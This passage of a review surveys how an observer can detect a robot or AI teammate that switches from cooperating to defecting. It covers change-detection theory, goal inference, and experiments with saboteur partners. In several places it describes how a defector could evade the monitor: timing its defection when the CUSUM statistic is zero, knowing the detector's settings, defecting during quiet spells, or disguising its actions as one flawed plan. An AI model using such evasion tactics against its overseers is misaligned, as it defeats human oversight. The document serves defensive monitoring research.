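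The gap gets wider as the signal gets weaker. For a continuously observed signal, Moustakides gives exact formulas for CUSUM:

average delay = (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / D

mean time to false alarm = (eʰ − h − 1) / D

These are good approximations for the simulated signal of Xie and colleagues, where D is only 0.005. With γ = 10,000, ln γ / D is about 1,840 steps, but the exact formulas give about 600. ln γ / D works well only when γD is very large, and here γD is 50, compared with about 3,100 in the kitchen.

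Individual delays also vary widely around the average. For the kitchen robot with h = 9.21, the standard deviation is about 15 steps, half the mean. Xie and colleagues' detector caught the small shift after 60 steps, although the average delay at that threshold would be over 200. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) plot another run with the same shift where Shiryaev's procedure took about 500 steps. An observer who can act only within a fixed window after the defection needs a high probability of an alarm in that window. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) optimises that probability instead of the average delay.

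### When the observer knows the hazard rate

If the hazard rate ρ is constant and known, Shiryaev's procedure has the shortest average delay for a given probability of false alarm α. As α goes to zero, the delay is approximately

|ln α| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|).

The second term in the denominator accounts for the passage of time. Before counting the evidence from the robot's actions, the odds that it has already switched grow by a factor of at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every step. In a 500-step shift with ρ = 1/500, this adds only 0.002 to D = 0.311. But if the robot's actions revealed nothing, so that D = 0, the formula would give about 2,300 steps for α = 1%. The observer would then raise an alarm because the robot was unlikely to have stayed cooperative that long.

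For the ordinary kitchen defector, α = 1% gives 4.61/0.313, or about 15 steps, which is half the earlier result and too low. After a long run of helpful actions, the probability of a switch is about 0.4%, as calculated earlier, and it has to reach 99%. In log odds, this is a rise from −5.5 to 4.6, which takes about 32 steps at 0.313 per step. The formula leaves out the rise from −5.5 to 0 because that part doesn't grow as α shrinks, but at α = 1% it is more than half of the total.

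The two kinds of false-alarm limit also differ in strictness. If robots switch after 500 steps on average, a 1% probability of a false alarm before the switch requires a mean time to false alarm of roughly 50,000 steps. The Bayesian observer in this example is therefore stricter than one with γ = 10,000.

Shiryaev's original theory requires independent actions and a constant hazard rate. The 2015 paper *On Asymptotic Optimality in Sequential Changepoint Detection* reviews a 2005 extension by Tartakovsky and Veeravalli to dependent data and many other distributions of the change point. An observer could therefore assume that defection is more likely near the end of a shift.

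### A teammate that picks its moment

Lorden's worst-case history is a reasonable assumption for deliberate defection, because the teammate may have seen the same record as the observer and can wait until detection would take longest. It may seem too pessimistic for a robot that breaks down at random, since the breakdown is unlikely to come at that moment.

In 1990 the statistician Y. Ritov gave another proof that CUSUM is optimal by treating detection as a game. One player, "nature", sees the actions so far and decides when to make the change. The other, the observer, decides when to raise the alarm. CUSUM is the observer's best strategy when nature makes the delay as long as possible.

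Moustakides's 2008 paper derives all three criteria from a similar idea. He calls whatever causes the change the "change mechanism" and asks what information it uses.

| What the change mechanism uses | What the observer knows about its timing | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|---|
| nothing from the record | the probability of a change at each step | Bayesian |
| nothing from the record | nothing | Pollak |
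| the record of past actions | nothing | Lorden |

On this account, Lorden's criterion applies to a different kind of change from the others and isn't just a more pessimistic version of them. Moustakides also warns that simulations in which the change point is independent of the record favour detectors that rely on this independence. Naik and colleagues' robot arm, for instance, switches scripts at a random step, so their results don't show how well the same detector would do against an arm that used the record to decide when to switch.

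CUSUM is slowest on average to detect a defection that begins when W is zero. A robot that knows the detector can compute W from its own actions and defect as soon as W returns to zero. In the kitchen model, this lengthens the average delay by only about one step compared with defecting at a random moment, because while the robot cooperates, W is at zero after about 59% of steps and usually low after the rest. The observer therefore gives up little by preparing for an opponent who chooses when to defect, but this protects only against well-timed defection. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, point out that Lorden's formula also assumes post-change behaviour that doesn't depend on γ. A defector who knows the detector's settings can violate that assumption.

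If the robot's goal and behaviour can change only when it receives a new instruction, and the observer sees each instruction arrive, the observer needs to consider only those steps as possible starting points for a defection. Moustakides proves that a CUSUM restricted in this way is optimal for a continuous signal when the events that can trigger a change occur at random with a constant average rate. It detects changes faster than ordinary CUSUM, but the gain is large only when the events are rare.

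A teammate may also know things that aren't in the observer's record, such as how full the oven is or what it plans to do next. Moustakides (2019), in *Detecting Changes in Hidden Markov Models*, studies this case with a signal that starts to follow a hidden, drifting state after the change. A mechanism that sees the state can make the change when the next observation is likely to look normal. He measures the probability of an alarm at the very first observation after the change, and compares a detector designed for a mechanism that can't see the state with one designed for a mechanism that can. For his numerical example, with one false alarm per 100 steps on average, his formulas give these worst-case probabilities:

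| | Mechanism can't see the state | Mechanism sees the state |
|---|---|---|
| Detector designed for a mechanism that can't | 15.2% | 0.2% |
| Detector designed for a mechanism that can | 11.4% | 3.5% |

The 0.2% is lower than the 1% probability of a false alarm on an ordinary step, so at the worst moment an actual change makes an alarm less likely. The more cautious design loses about four percentage points if the mechanism does not have access to the state. That loss seems well worth accepting for a teammate that might be hostile, since the observer can rarely be sure what the teammate knows.

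### When actions depend on the past

Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that Lai's lower bound still holds for dependent actions if the average log-likelihood ratio per step after the change converges to a positive constant and an additional condition is met. That constant then replaces D in the bound. CUSUM is not always exactly optimal for dependent actions. Even when its statistic has just reset to zero, the expected delay also depends on the state of the kitchen.

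The delay for a particular defection can then be very different from what the long-run average of D predicts. Suppose busy and quiet spells of 50 steps alternate, and a defector behaves differently from a cooperative robot only when the kitchen is busy. If D is 0.622 in busy spells and zero in quiet ones, the average is 0.311 and the formula still gives a delay of 30 steps. But a robot that defects at the start of a quiet spell behaves like a cooperative one for 50 steps, and the alarm takes about 15 more to trigger, for a total delay of about 65 steps.

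A defection can also develop in stages. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli, 2017) studies changes that pass through several temporary phases before settling down. Its detectors require a model of how the data behave in each phase, but not the length of each phase, and they are asymptotically optimal under both Lorden's and Pollak's criteria. In the kitchen, a robot might be unhelpful 20% of the time for its first 50 steps of defection and 40% of the time after that. The first phase would supply 2.2 of the 9.21 units of evidence needed, and the second would take about 22 steps to supply the rest, so even an observer who weighed each phase correctly would need about 72 steps.

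### When the cooperative model is an estimate

The guarantee on false alarms can fail if the observer has to estimate f₀, because it relies on the likelihood ratio averaging one while the robot cooperates. Suppose the observer believes that a cooperative robot is unhelpful 10% of the time, but the true rate for this robot is 15%. The likelihood ratio then averages 1.17. With h = 9.21, the mean time to false alarm falls from about 90,000 steps to about 3,000, well below the 10,000 that the threshold was supposed to guarantee. If the true rate is above about 23%, W tends to rise even while the robot cooperates, and a false alarm will come fairly soon.

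Errors of this size are easy to make. After watching a robot with a true rate of 15% for 50 steps, the observer's estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so an estimate of 10% would not be unusual. After 300 steps the standard error is about two points, but by then more than half the shift is over. An observer can raise the threshold to allow for the uncertainty, but this lengthens the delay. The limit of ln γ / D therefore applies to an observer with complete knowledge of both f₀ and f₁. An observer who has to learn either of them during the task should expect to take longer.

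## How can an observer infer goals that change?

The detectors described so far compare two distributions, f₀ and f₁. One way to get these distributions is to derive them from the teammate's possible goals. An observer who can calculate how the robot would act if its goal were to serve dinner, and how it would act if its goal were to ruin dinner, can judge which goal better explains each action. This is called inverse planning because it infers a goal from actions, whereas planning derives actions from a goal. The simplest version assumes that the goal never changes, so it must be modified before it can detect a defector.

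### From goals to likelihood ratios

Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying a plate along a corridor. The cook's counter is four steps to its left, and the oven is six steps to its right. The observer starts by listing the robot's two possible goals, which are to put the plate on the counter or to stand in front of the oven and block it.

The observer next computes the value of each action under each goal. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) define the value Q_g(s, a) as minus the cost of the best plan for goal g that begins in situation s with action a. Suppose every step costs 1 and a robot is heading for the counter. A step left is worth −4 because the whole trip then takes four steps. A step right is worth −6 because the robot has to step back before making the same four-step trip.

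A softmax function turns these values into probabilities:

π(a | s, g) = exp(Q_g(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q_g(s, a′)/T),

with the sum running over all actions a′ available in that situation. The temperature T sets how often the teammate departs from its best action. When T is close to zero it almost never does, and when T is very large it acts nearly at random. With T = 1, the corridor gives these numbers:

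| Action | Total steps to the counter | Total steps to the oven | Probability if serving | Probability if blocking | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| step left | 4 | 8 | 0.665 | 0.090 | −2 |
| wait | 5 | 7 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0 |
| step right | 6 | 6 | 0.090 | 0.665 | +2 |

Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each goal by the probability of the action under that goal and rescaling so that the results add up to one. If the observer starts with a 1% probability that the robot wants to block the oven, one step right raises it to 7%, and three steps right raise it to 80%.

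The last column of the table contains the log-likelihood ratios that a change detector needs, with "serving" as f₀ and "blocking" as f₁. CUSUM can add them up directly. In Jarboui and Perchet's formulation, the probability of each new observation is the probability of the new situation, given the previous situation and action, times the probability of the teammate's action in the new situation. The first factor, which describes the environment's randomness, is the same whatever the teammate wants, so it cancels out of the ratio.

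Inverse planning also gives separate values of f₀ and f₁ for each situation, which the simple record of helpful and unhelpful actions could not. In the corridor, each step by a robot whose goal is to block the oven supplies 1.15 units of information. If the counter and the oven were both to the left, every action would have a log-likelihood ratio of zero until the routes to them diverged.

Inverse planning requires solving a planning problem for every candidate goal. Ying and colleagues keep this manageable by searching for plans only from the situations that come up. They compared their model's inferences with the judgements of 120 people, who watched animations of a human and a robot fetching one of four gems from a maze and marked the gems they thought the pair might be after. Half of the participants also saw an instruction from the human to the robot, such as a request for the blue key.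 The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.96 with the human judgements, which is good evidence that inverse planning resembles the way people infer the goals of a cooperating team. The study provides little evidence about detecting defection, because the model treats the human and the robot as a single agent with one shared goal and so can't represent either of them leaving the team.

### A long record under a fixed goal

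Ying and colleagues give each goal a weight and multiply it by the probability of every action since the start, given that goal. As with the running total in the earlier kitchen example, a teammate can build up so much evidence of cooperation that a later defection can't outweigh it in time.

After 400 cooperative steps of the 500-step shift, the log-odds of defection are about −90. If the robot then defects, the observer needs about 290 steps to get back to even odds, but only 100 remain.

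The fixed-goal model leaves out the hypothesis that the robot cooperated sincerely, or at least consistently, and then stopped. Better planning models or more accurate action probabilities would not fix this, since they would make evidence for a cooperative goal build up even faster while the robot cooperates.

### A filter for changing goals

To include that hypothesis, the observer can treat the goal as a hidden state that may change between steps. This makes the model a hidden Markov model: the next goal depends only on the current one, and the observer sees actions instead of goals. Let A(h, g) be the probability that a teammate with goal h has goal g at the next step. The observer then updates the probability of each goal in two stages:

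p̃ₙ(g) = Σ pₙ₋₁(h) · A(h, g), with the sum running over all goals h

pₙ(g) ∝ p̃ₙ(g) · π(aₙ | sₙ, g)

The first line accounts for a possible change of goal, and the second applies Bayes' rule to the latest action. Inverse planning with a fixed goal is the special case in which A(g, g) = 1 for every goal g.

Suppose there are two goals, cooperation and defection, and a cooperative teammate switches permanently to defection with hazard rate ρ. An observer who does inverse planning is then running Shiryaev's procedure. The first line gives the probability of defection as pₙ₋₁ + (1 − pₙ₋₁)ρ, which is the first step of the procedure. The second line is the other step, with π(aₙ | sₙ, defection)/π(aₙ | sₙ, cooperation) as the likelihood ratio.

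The hazard rate ρ limits how much past cooperation counts in the robot's favor. With ρ = 1/500, the log-odds of defection level off at about −5.5, as in the earlier example. Once the robot defects, the observer takes about 18 steps on average to reach even odds, compared with 290 if it assumes the goal is fixed. In effect, the observer counts only about 24 of the robot's 400 cooperative steps.

This model also covers a teammate that was hostile from the start but waited to defect, because its actions can have the same probabilities as those of a teammate whose goal changed.

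If the model also lets a defector return to cooperating, p becomes the probability that the teammate is hostile *now*. A run of helpful actions will then lower p even if the teammate certainly defected an hour ago. To keep track of past defection, an observer can split the cooperative state in two, one for a teammate that has never defected and one for a teammate that has defected and returned.

The psychology paper *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) pointed out that people often switch goals in the middle of a trajectory. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) allowed for such switches in a method for deciding whether a moving object is pursuing a goal or merely reacting to its surroundings. At step t, their observer multiplies its current probability for each goal by t/(t + 1) and spreads the remaining 1/(t + 1) equally over all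 the goals, so it does not need to choose a constant hazard rate.

The assumed chance of a switch is high at first and falls as the record gets longer. With two goals, the probability of defection can't be below about 0.12% after 400 actions, which is a log-odds of −6.7. After 4,000 actions the floor is −9.0, whereas assuming a fixed goal would have given about −900. Past cooperation still lowers the log-odds of defection, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its length. If no switch ever happens, allowing for one lowers the total log-likelihood over t steps by at most ln(t + 1), which is 6.2 for 500 steps.

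Orseau and colleagues show the effect with an object on a grid that heads for one coloured balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one instead. They measure each explanation by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better:

| Explanation of the path | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| an agent whose goal may switch | 30.3 |
| a device that reacts to what is in front of it | 64.5 |
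| an agent with one fixed goal | 92.1 |

If the model doesn't allow the goal to change, the object's path looks so irrational that a mindless device explains it better than any single goal does. Allowing changes makes it clear that an agent pursued one goal and then another. The model still can't identify the new goal immediately after the object turns. It identifies the green balloon with certainty only once the object has entered a corridor that leads there.

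This was one hand-made path, chosen to illustrate the method, and the aim was to explain it well, not to control false alarms. The 1/(t + 1) rule suits a defection detector poorly because it gives defection less weight as the task goes on, while an observer who fears a late defection would want it to give more. At the sixth step, the rule puts at least 8% on defection whatever the first five actions were.

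### Watching a robot arm change tasks

Jarboui and Perchet tested the combination of policies and change detection in what they call the copycat problem. A main agent works through a series of tasks without announcing when it switches. A second agent, the copycat, sees only the situations and the main agent's actions, and must infer the current task from them. In the first experiment, the main agent moves a simulated robot hand to a target position, and a new target is drawn each time it succeeds.

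The copycat uses the optimal policy for each possible target as its model of behaviour, and runs CUSUM with the parameter-learning method described earlier. In the 500-step run that Jarboui and Perchet plot, the log-likelihood ratio begins below zero, settles near zero and turns positive after the target changes. The copycat restarts when it detects the change. The main agent occasionally takes a random action, which makes the ratio jump, but these isolated jumps never reach the alarm threshold of 50, which is far above the 9.21 used in the kitchen. The copycat's estimate of the target is also clearly more reliable than one fitted to the last ten observations.

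Two further experiments more closely resemble the problem of detecting defection. In them, the hand has to push an object to a target, or pick it up and place it there. The hand first has to reach the object wherever the target is, so its early movements reveal almost nothing about the target's location. Once the hand begins to push, the copycat detects a change, even though the task is the same. This false detection is useful to Jarboui and Perchet, because discarding the uninformative movements improves the estimate of the target. But an observer who treated every change as a sign of defection would raise a false alarm each time a loyal robot moved on to the next part of its job.

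The observer can avoid this by including the ordinary tasks among the candidate goals and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones. Suppose the corridor has a sink beside the oven, and a cooperative robot sometimes takes a dirty plate to the sink. At each step, the robot switches its goal between the counter and the sink with probability 1/20, and it turns hostile with probability 1/500. The robot is heading for the counter when it turns around and takes four steps to the right.

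| | Probability that the robot wants to block the oven, after four steps right |
|---|---|
| Observer considers counter and oven only | 87% |
| Observer considers counter, sink and oven | 5% |

The second observer also concludes that the robot has changed its goal, but the sink is a much more common reason to go that way. The robot's actions when it arrives will distinguish the two explanations. Until then, more steps to the right hardly help, because they are equally likely under both goals. The longer list of goals prevents a false alarm here, but it would also delay detection of a real defector until the robot reached the end of the corridor.

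Both observers need to know how a robot with each goal behaves. Jarboui and Perchet tested what happens when the copycat has to learn this from examples. They trained an imitation-learning algorithm on actions labelled with the task, then compared its policy with the true one over 100 simulations of five 20-step tasks. With the true policy, the simple estimate from recent observations kept improving until just before the next change, but with the learned policy, the estimates stopped improving earlier. More observations of the current task can't correct an error in the policy, so an observer who learns from recordings what cooperation looks like may keep some of that error for the whole shift.

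### Mistakes and detours

A cooperative teammate that makes mistakes can look as if it has switched goals, particularly to an observer who assumes it is more rational than it is. In the corridor, lowering the observer's assumed T from 1 to 0.5 doubles the log-likelihood ratio of a step in the wrong direction from 2 to 4. CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 then raises an alarm after three such steps in a row. If the robot does act with T = 0.5, it goes the wrong way only 1.6% of the time, and the mean time to a false alarm is about 195,000 steps when every step offers a choice like the one in the corridor. If the robot instead acts with T = 2, it goes the wrong way 19% of the time and causes a false alarm about every 85 steps.

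Orseau and colleagues account for an agent's unknown error rate by averaging over 50 possible rates, from always taking a best action to never taking one. In one of their examples, an object takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36. Under their method, a goal-directed agent still explains the object's path better than a device does, with a negative log-likelihood of 72.0 compared with 83.5.

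A more forgiving observer takes longer to detect real defections. In the helpful-or-unhelpful record, a defector is unhelpful 40% of the time. With a threshold of 9.21, an observer who expects a cooperative robot to be unhelpful 10% of the time needs about 30 steps to detect the change. An observer who allows for 15% needs about 50 steps, and one who allows for 20% needs about 88.

Detours are a different problem because their steps come from a single mistake rather than several independent ones. A robot that wrongly believes it needs a key from the other end of the corridor will take several steps in that direction. Under the softmax model with T = 1, five steps to the right add 10 units of evidence, so this one mistake is enough to trigger an alarm.

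*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces Sequential Inverse Plan Search, an algorithm that models mistakes as flaws in the agent's plan rather than in each action. It assumes that the agent limits its search for a plan to a random amount of effort. The agent then carries out whatever partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, known as particles, each consisting of a goal and a plan. With each new observation, the observer extends the plans where necessary and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what happened.

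This lets the observer follow an agent that walks towards a gem, realises that it lacks the key for the second door and turns back. The observer can even recognise what an agent wanted after an irreversible failure, such as using up its only key on the wrong door.

The difference can greatly change how much evidence a defection detector gets. Suppose 2% of a cooperative robot's plans begin with a detour to the right. Five steps to the right are then at most 50 times as likely from a robot that wants to block the oven as from a cooperative one, so they supply at most ln 50 = 3.9 units of evidence instead of 10. Further steps on the same detour add no evidence. This makes the detector less likely to mistake bad planning for defection, but it also makes a defector harder to detect if all its actions could belong to one bad plan.

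Sequential Inverse Plan Search doesn't allow the goal to change. The model, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, draws the agent's goal once at the start and then updates only the plan. The algorithm can bring back a goal it had discarded, but when it proposes a new goal for a particle, it also generates a new history from the first step, and that history has to account for everything the observer has seen. If a teammate cooperated for 400 steps and then defected, the observer would have to infer either that it was loyal but made very bad plans for a long time, or that it was hostile from the beginning but helped anyway until it defected.

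In principle, the observer could add a goal transition to the model and compare replanning and switching as explanations for the same behaviour. This is difficult in practice because switches are rare. With 100 particles and a hazard rate of 1/500, a new defection hypothesis would appear only about once every five steps, and it might soon be discarded. The observer would probably need to reserve some particles for defection and correct their weights to compensate.

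An observer can usually tell a detour from a change of goal by waiting, since a robot on a detour eventually comes back. Waiting is reasonable when a few more steps of sabotage would do little damage.

### When the goals are unknown

So far the observer has had a list of goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates goals from recorded behaviour. It represents them as reward functions, which assign a number to each action in each situation. Standard methods fit one reward function to the whole record, but several newer methods, mostly developed to study animals, let the reward function change over time.

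In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues model long stretches of animal behaviour as a sequence of short decision processes, each with its own reward function. The animal's next goal can depend on its earlier decisions as well as its current situation. On simulated and real animal data, this model did better than models without the history dependence.

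*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small recurrent neural network to summarise the history. At each step the network assigns a weight to each of K possible goals. The method multiplies this weight by the probability of the observed action under that goal's reward function and then normalises, much as the filter above does. The network replaces the filter's fixed table of switching probabilities, so the chance of a switch can depend on everything that has happened so far.

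Sheng and colleagues first test their method on a simple case of an abandoned goal. An agent on a 5 × 5 grid tries to reach one corner but keeps meeting barriers. Each encounter adds one to a hidden frustration counter c, and the agent gives up and heads for the opposite corner with probability 0.15c, up to a maximum of 0.9. A constant hazard rate can't describe this agent, because its chance of giving up rises from zero before the first barrier to 60% after the fourth. In the example they plot, the method's estimate of the goal follows the rising frustration and switches sharply after repeated encounters.

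The new method's advantage over a model with memoryless switching was modest. Its error in the estimated values for the "abandon" goal was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for the memoryless model and about 6.7 for methods that assume a single reward. For the original goal, one of the single-reward methods had the smallest error, 2.06 compared with 2.40 for the new method, although the paper's text states that the new method had the lowest error for both goals. The basic idea still seems useful for detecting defection. If a teammate is more likely to defect after being overruled or obstructed, the observer can raise the hazard rate after seeing such an event.

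The same method found three patterns in recordings of thirsty mice exploring a maze, and the researchers labelled them water-seeking, returning home and exploring. In recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, it found four: approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. Switching between these patterns is not defection. Grasping and carrying, for example, are parts of the same job, like reaching and pushing in the copycat experiment. The learned reward functions show that behaviour is organised around different aims at different times, but someone still has to decide which aims are hostile.

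The number of goals is also hard to choose. On the robot-arm data, each added goal, up to six, improved the fit to recordings the model hadn't seen. With five or more goals, though, the segments were too short to interpret, and the new goals captured brief adjustments of the gripper. An observer who chose the number by fit alone would constantly infer switches between goals.

None of these methods can yet raise an alarm during a task. Sheng and colleagues' method needs the complete recording before it starts, and they say that real-time monitoring would require an explicit probability of moving from one goal to another, which would mean using the filter again. Their early version with these probabilities predicted behaviour about equally well, but its reward functions were harder to interpret. Offline methods may still help an observer prepare. The observer could use past shifts to learn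 the cooperative goals and how often they change, then run the filter during the next shift. Defection is harder to learn this way because the past shifts may not contain any.

A more basic problem is that infinitely many reward functions can be consistent with the same behaviour, and letting the reward change over time allows still more explanations. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the choice by preferring explanations with as few switches as possible. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking random errors for new goals, but it has the same effect as a low hazard rate on an observer watching for defection. An observer that expects fewer switches needs more evidence to recognise a real one.

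## How well do detectors perform in experiments?

In simulations, the fastest methods detect a teammate's defection within a few steps. But researchers often don't report how many false alarms these methods raise, which makes it hard to compare their speed with the theoretical limits. Most of the simulated teammates also follow scripts that the observer already knows.

### Three steps or five

Naik and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, using their two robot arms. It covers 1,200 episodes and all twelve switches between Helper, Competitor, Blocker and Passive. Their own detector, UA-ToM, is a small neural network attached to a robot-control model that stays fixed. It keeps a running summary of the episode, predicts the other arm's next movement and estimates the probability that a switch has just happened. They trained UA-ToM and the other learned detectors on the same labelled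 examples of the twelve switches.

| Detector | How it works | Switches detected within 3 steps | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-ToM | running summary plus prediction errors | 85.7% | 83.0–89.2% |
| Mamba | network that carries a compressed state forward | 85.0% | 81.8–87.3% |
| Transformer | network that looks back over earlier steps | 82.5% | 79.2–83.8% |
| LIAM | network that infers the other agent's intent | 62.4% | 56.8–68.2% |
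| Bayesian online changepoint detection | run lengths, computed from another network's errors | 58.1% | 52.8–60.8% |
| GRU | standard recurrent network | 33.2% | 27.3–37.8% |
| Bayesian theory of mind | inverse planning with 100 particles | 30.4% | 24.7–33.8% |

Every detector in the table scores 100% when the tolerance is five steps instead of three. Each step lasts 50 milliseconds, so the ranking depends on whether an alarm has to come within 150 milliseconds or 250. UA-ToM's lead over Mamba is smaller than the variation between runs.

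The tolerance applies in both directions, so an alarm up to three steps before the switch counts as a detection, even though it is a false alarm. Naik and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, and a detection rate can be misleading without one. An observer that ignored the other arm and raised an alarm at random on one step in five would have a 79% chance of raising one within three steps of the switch and a 91% chance within five. It would also raise about 40 alarms in a 200-step episode.

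UA-ToM is surely better than that, but the main clue to its false alarms is an F1 score of 0.558 from a single training run. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of switches that the detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. If UA-ToM caught between 86% and 100% of the switches in that test, only about 40% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers removed the prediction-error signal, the score fell to 0.121. The most useful evidence was therefore the mismatch between the predicted and observed movements, which a log-likelihood ratio also measures.

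The low scores of the two Bayesian methods are weak evidence against the methods. Naik and colleagues ran Bayesian online changepoint detection on the prediction errors of the GRU, one of the slowest networks in the table. Their version of Bayesian theory of mind distinguished the four scripts less clearly than any other detector did, so a better model of the scripts might have made this version faster.

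### A median of 2 steps and a mean of 9.9

Naik and colleagues report a median delay of 2 steps for UA-ToM and a mean of 9.9. Three-quarters of the delays were 3 steps or less, so the slowest quarter would have to average at least 33 steps to produce that mean. This is impossible if UA-ToM caught every switch within 5 steps. The GRU's numbers conflict in the same way, since at least a quarter of its delays were 6 steps or more.

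The two averages may come from different tests, or the mean may include missed switches. The researchers report an average delay of 86.2 steps for a robot with no detector, so they apparently count a missed switch as a long delay. If UA-ToM missed about 9% of the switches, at 86.2 steps each, and caught the rest after 2 steps, its mean delay would be 9.9 steps. The share of missed switches would be more useful than either average to an observer worried about the worst cases.

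### Fewer collisions, but only in the shorter test

In the 200-step episodes, a robot that never reacted to the switch averaged 2.34 collisions after it. A collision means that the tips of the two arms came within 10 centimetres of each other. Robots with a detector averaged 1.11 collisions, which is 52% fewer. Detector speed made little difference. The robot using Bayesian theory of mind, the slowest method, averaged 1.20 collisions, while a robot that was told the moment of the switch averaged 1.07.

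Naik and colleagues then ran a longer test, with 300-step episodes and ten runs. They also counted how many of the steps after the switch the arms spent within 15 centimetres of each other.

| Robot | Collisions after the switch, 200-step test | Collisions after the switch, 300-step test | Steps at close range, 300-step test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | 2.34 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Told the moment of the switch | 1.07 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
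| UA-ToM | 1.01 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Mamba | 1.11 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| LIAM | 0.99 | 3.4 | 13.4 |

The benefit disappeared in the longer test. Naik and colleagues emphasise that UA-ToM spent less time at close range than the robot that was told about the switch, which they attribute to UA-ToM changing its movement more gradually. But the robot without a detector did about as well as UA-ToM on both measures, and they don't discuss why. LIAM detected 97.3% of the switches but spent nearly three times as long at close range as the robot that ignored them.

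The 52% reduction is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much detection helps. A robot that changes its plan after a correct alarm can still move into the other arm's path, and in this test some reactions seem to have been worse than keeping the original plan.

### Partners that cooperate first

In Overcooked, the partner is Reliable, Lazy, Erratic or a Saboteur, but its type shows only after the cooperative warm-up.

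Naik and colleagues report each detector's average detection rate minus one standard deviation across runs, to show how it does in a bad run. In the hardest of the four settings, a version of a small kitchen called Cramped Room, this figure was 87% for UA-ToM, 83% for the Transformer and 57% for the GRU. In the other three settings, UA-ToM and the Transformer both reached at least 97%, and the GRU reached between 86% and 92%. In a separate test in Cramped Room, UA-ToM's average detection delay was 13.3 steps, compared with 26.4 without the component that looks back over recent steps.

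These results pool the partner types, so they don't show how often the Saboteur escaped detection. Only the Saboteur tries to ruin the meal, and it may be much easier or harder to detect than a Lazy partner.

### Speed at the price of false alarms

In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) count the false alarms from a detector that monitors only the team's reward. In their simulation, a speaker sees the colour of a goal and sends a message to a listener, who has to move to the landmark of that colour. The two agents learn over 40,000 episodes of 25 steps each. Halfway through training, the researchers change which landmark earns the reward. No teammate defects, but the change could affect the reward in a similar way.

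The detector gets one number per episode, the total reward. It averages the last eight episodes, measures how fast that average is changing, and tests whether the ten most recent of these measurements differ from earlier ones. The researchers compared it with a version that tests the average directly and one that tests the raw rewards. The results are averages over three runs, except for the raw-reward version, which made a detection in only one run.

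| Detector | Delay | False alarms before the change | Episodes per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 251 episodes | 10.7 | about 1,900 |
| Average reward only | 104 episodes | 298 | about 67 |
| Raw reward | 18,424 episodes | 0 | none occurred |

The second detector may not have detected anything, even though its delay was less than half that of the full method. If its alarms came at random, once every 67 episodes on average, the first one after the change would arrive about 67 episodes later. The actual delay was longer, and the detector raised alarms no more often after the change than before it. In a second experiment, where the landmarks changed colour, it had a delay of 52 episodes and raised 300 false alarms before the change, which is again close to chance.

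The full method seems to respond to the change. At one false alarm per 1,900 episodes, the probability of an accidental alarm within 251 episodes is only about 13%. But there were only three runs, and the delay had a standard deviation of 196 episodes.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. When the landmarks changed colour, averaging over five or ten episodes instead of eight increased the delay from 262 episodes to 674 or 1,100. Giving recent changes less weight cut the delay to 142 episodes but raised the number of false alarms from 8 to 44. Giving them full weight made the detector miss the change in all three runs. The researchers compared these settings on the same three runs they used for the main colour-change result, so the chosen settings may do worse on new runs.

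A delay of 251 episodes is about 6,300 steps. If the kitchen produced one score per shift, the observer would need 251 shifts to notice the defection. Reward monitoring of this kind might catch a robot whose work has been poor for months, but it can't catch one that defects partway through a single task.

### A poor detector can be worse than none

False alarms can also harm a team whose members are all cooperating. Ravula and colleagues tested this in their hunting game, where one of the two predators may change targets. Their detector is a neural network designed for images. Its input is a grid with one row for each possible prey and one column for each recent step. Each cell holds the probability that the teammate would take the action it took at that step if it were chasing that prey. When the teammate changes targets, the high values move from one row to another.

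| Steps in the grid | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 88% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 14 | 53% |
| 10 | 22% |

The network has to identify both the old target and the new one, or classify the target as unchanged, which makes 31 possible answers with six prey. The teammate's actions are also noisy. By the paper's formula, a predator in the open takes the planned step only about 59% of the time, so ten steps provide little evidence. A grid that covers more steps delays the answer, because the network checks for a change in the middle of the grid. A 20-step grid adds a delay of about ten steps.

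Only a team that always knew the teammate's target finished sooner than the predators with the 20-step detector. With a 14-step or 10-step detector, the predators took longer than a team that ignored possible switches. The slowest team used a Bayesian changepoint method, which assumes that the actions between two switches come from the same distribution. That assumption is wrong here because a predator's next step depends on where its prey is.

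Ravula and colleagues repeated the test with teammates that never switched. The 20-step detector did no measurable harm, but the two shortest grids and the Bayesian method again slowed the team down. A detector that often discards valid evidence about a teammate that has not switched can do more harm than the switches it is meant to detect.

### Running errors and degrees of cooperation

In 2018, Everett and Roberts introduced the switching agent model, which keeps a running error for the policy the other agent is assumed to follow. When the error gets too large, the observer infers a switch. In *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), Mridul, Khan and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that choose their actions partly at random. They left the original model out of their experiments because it doesn't specify how the error should decay.

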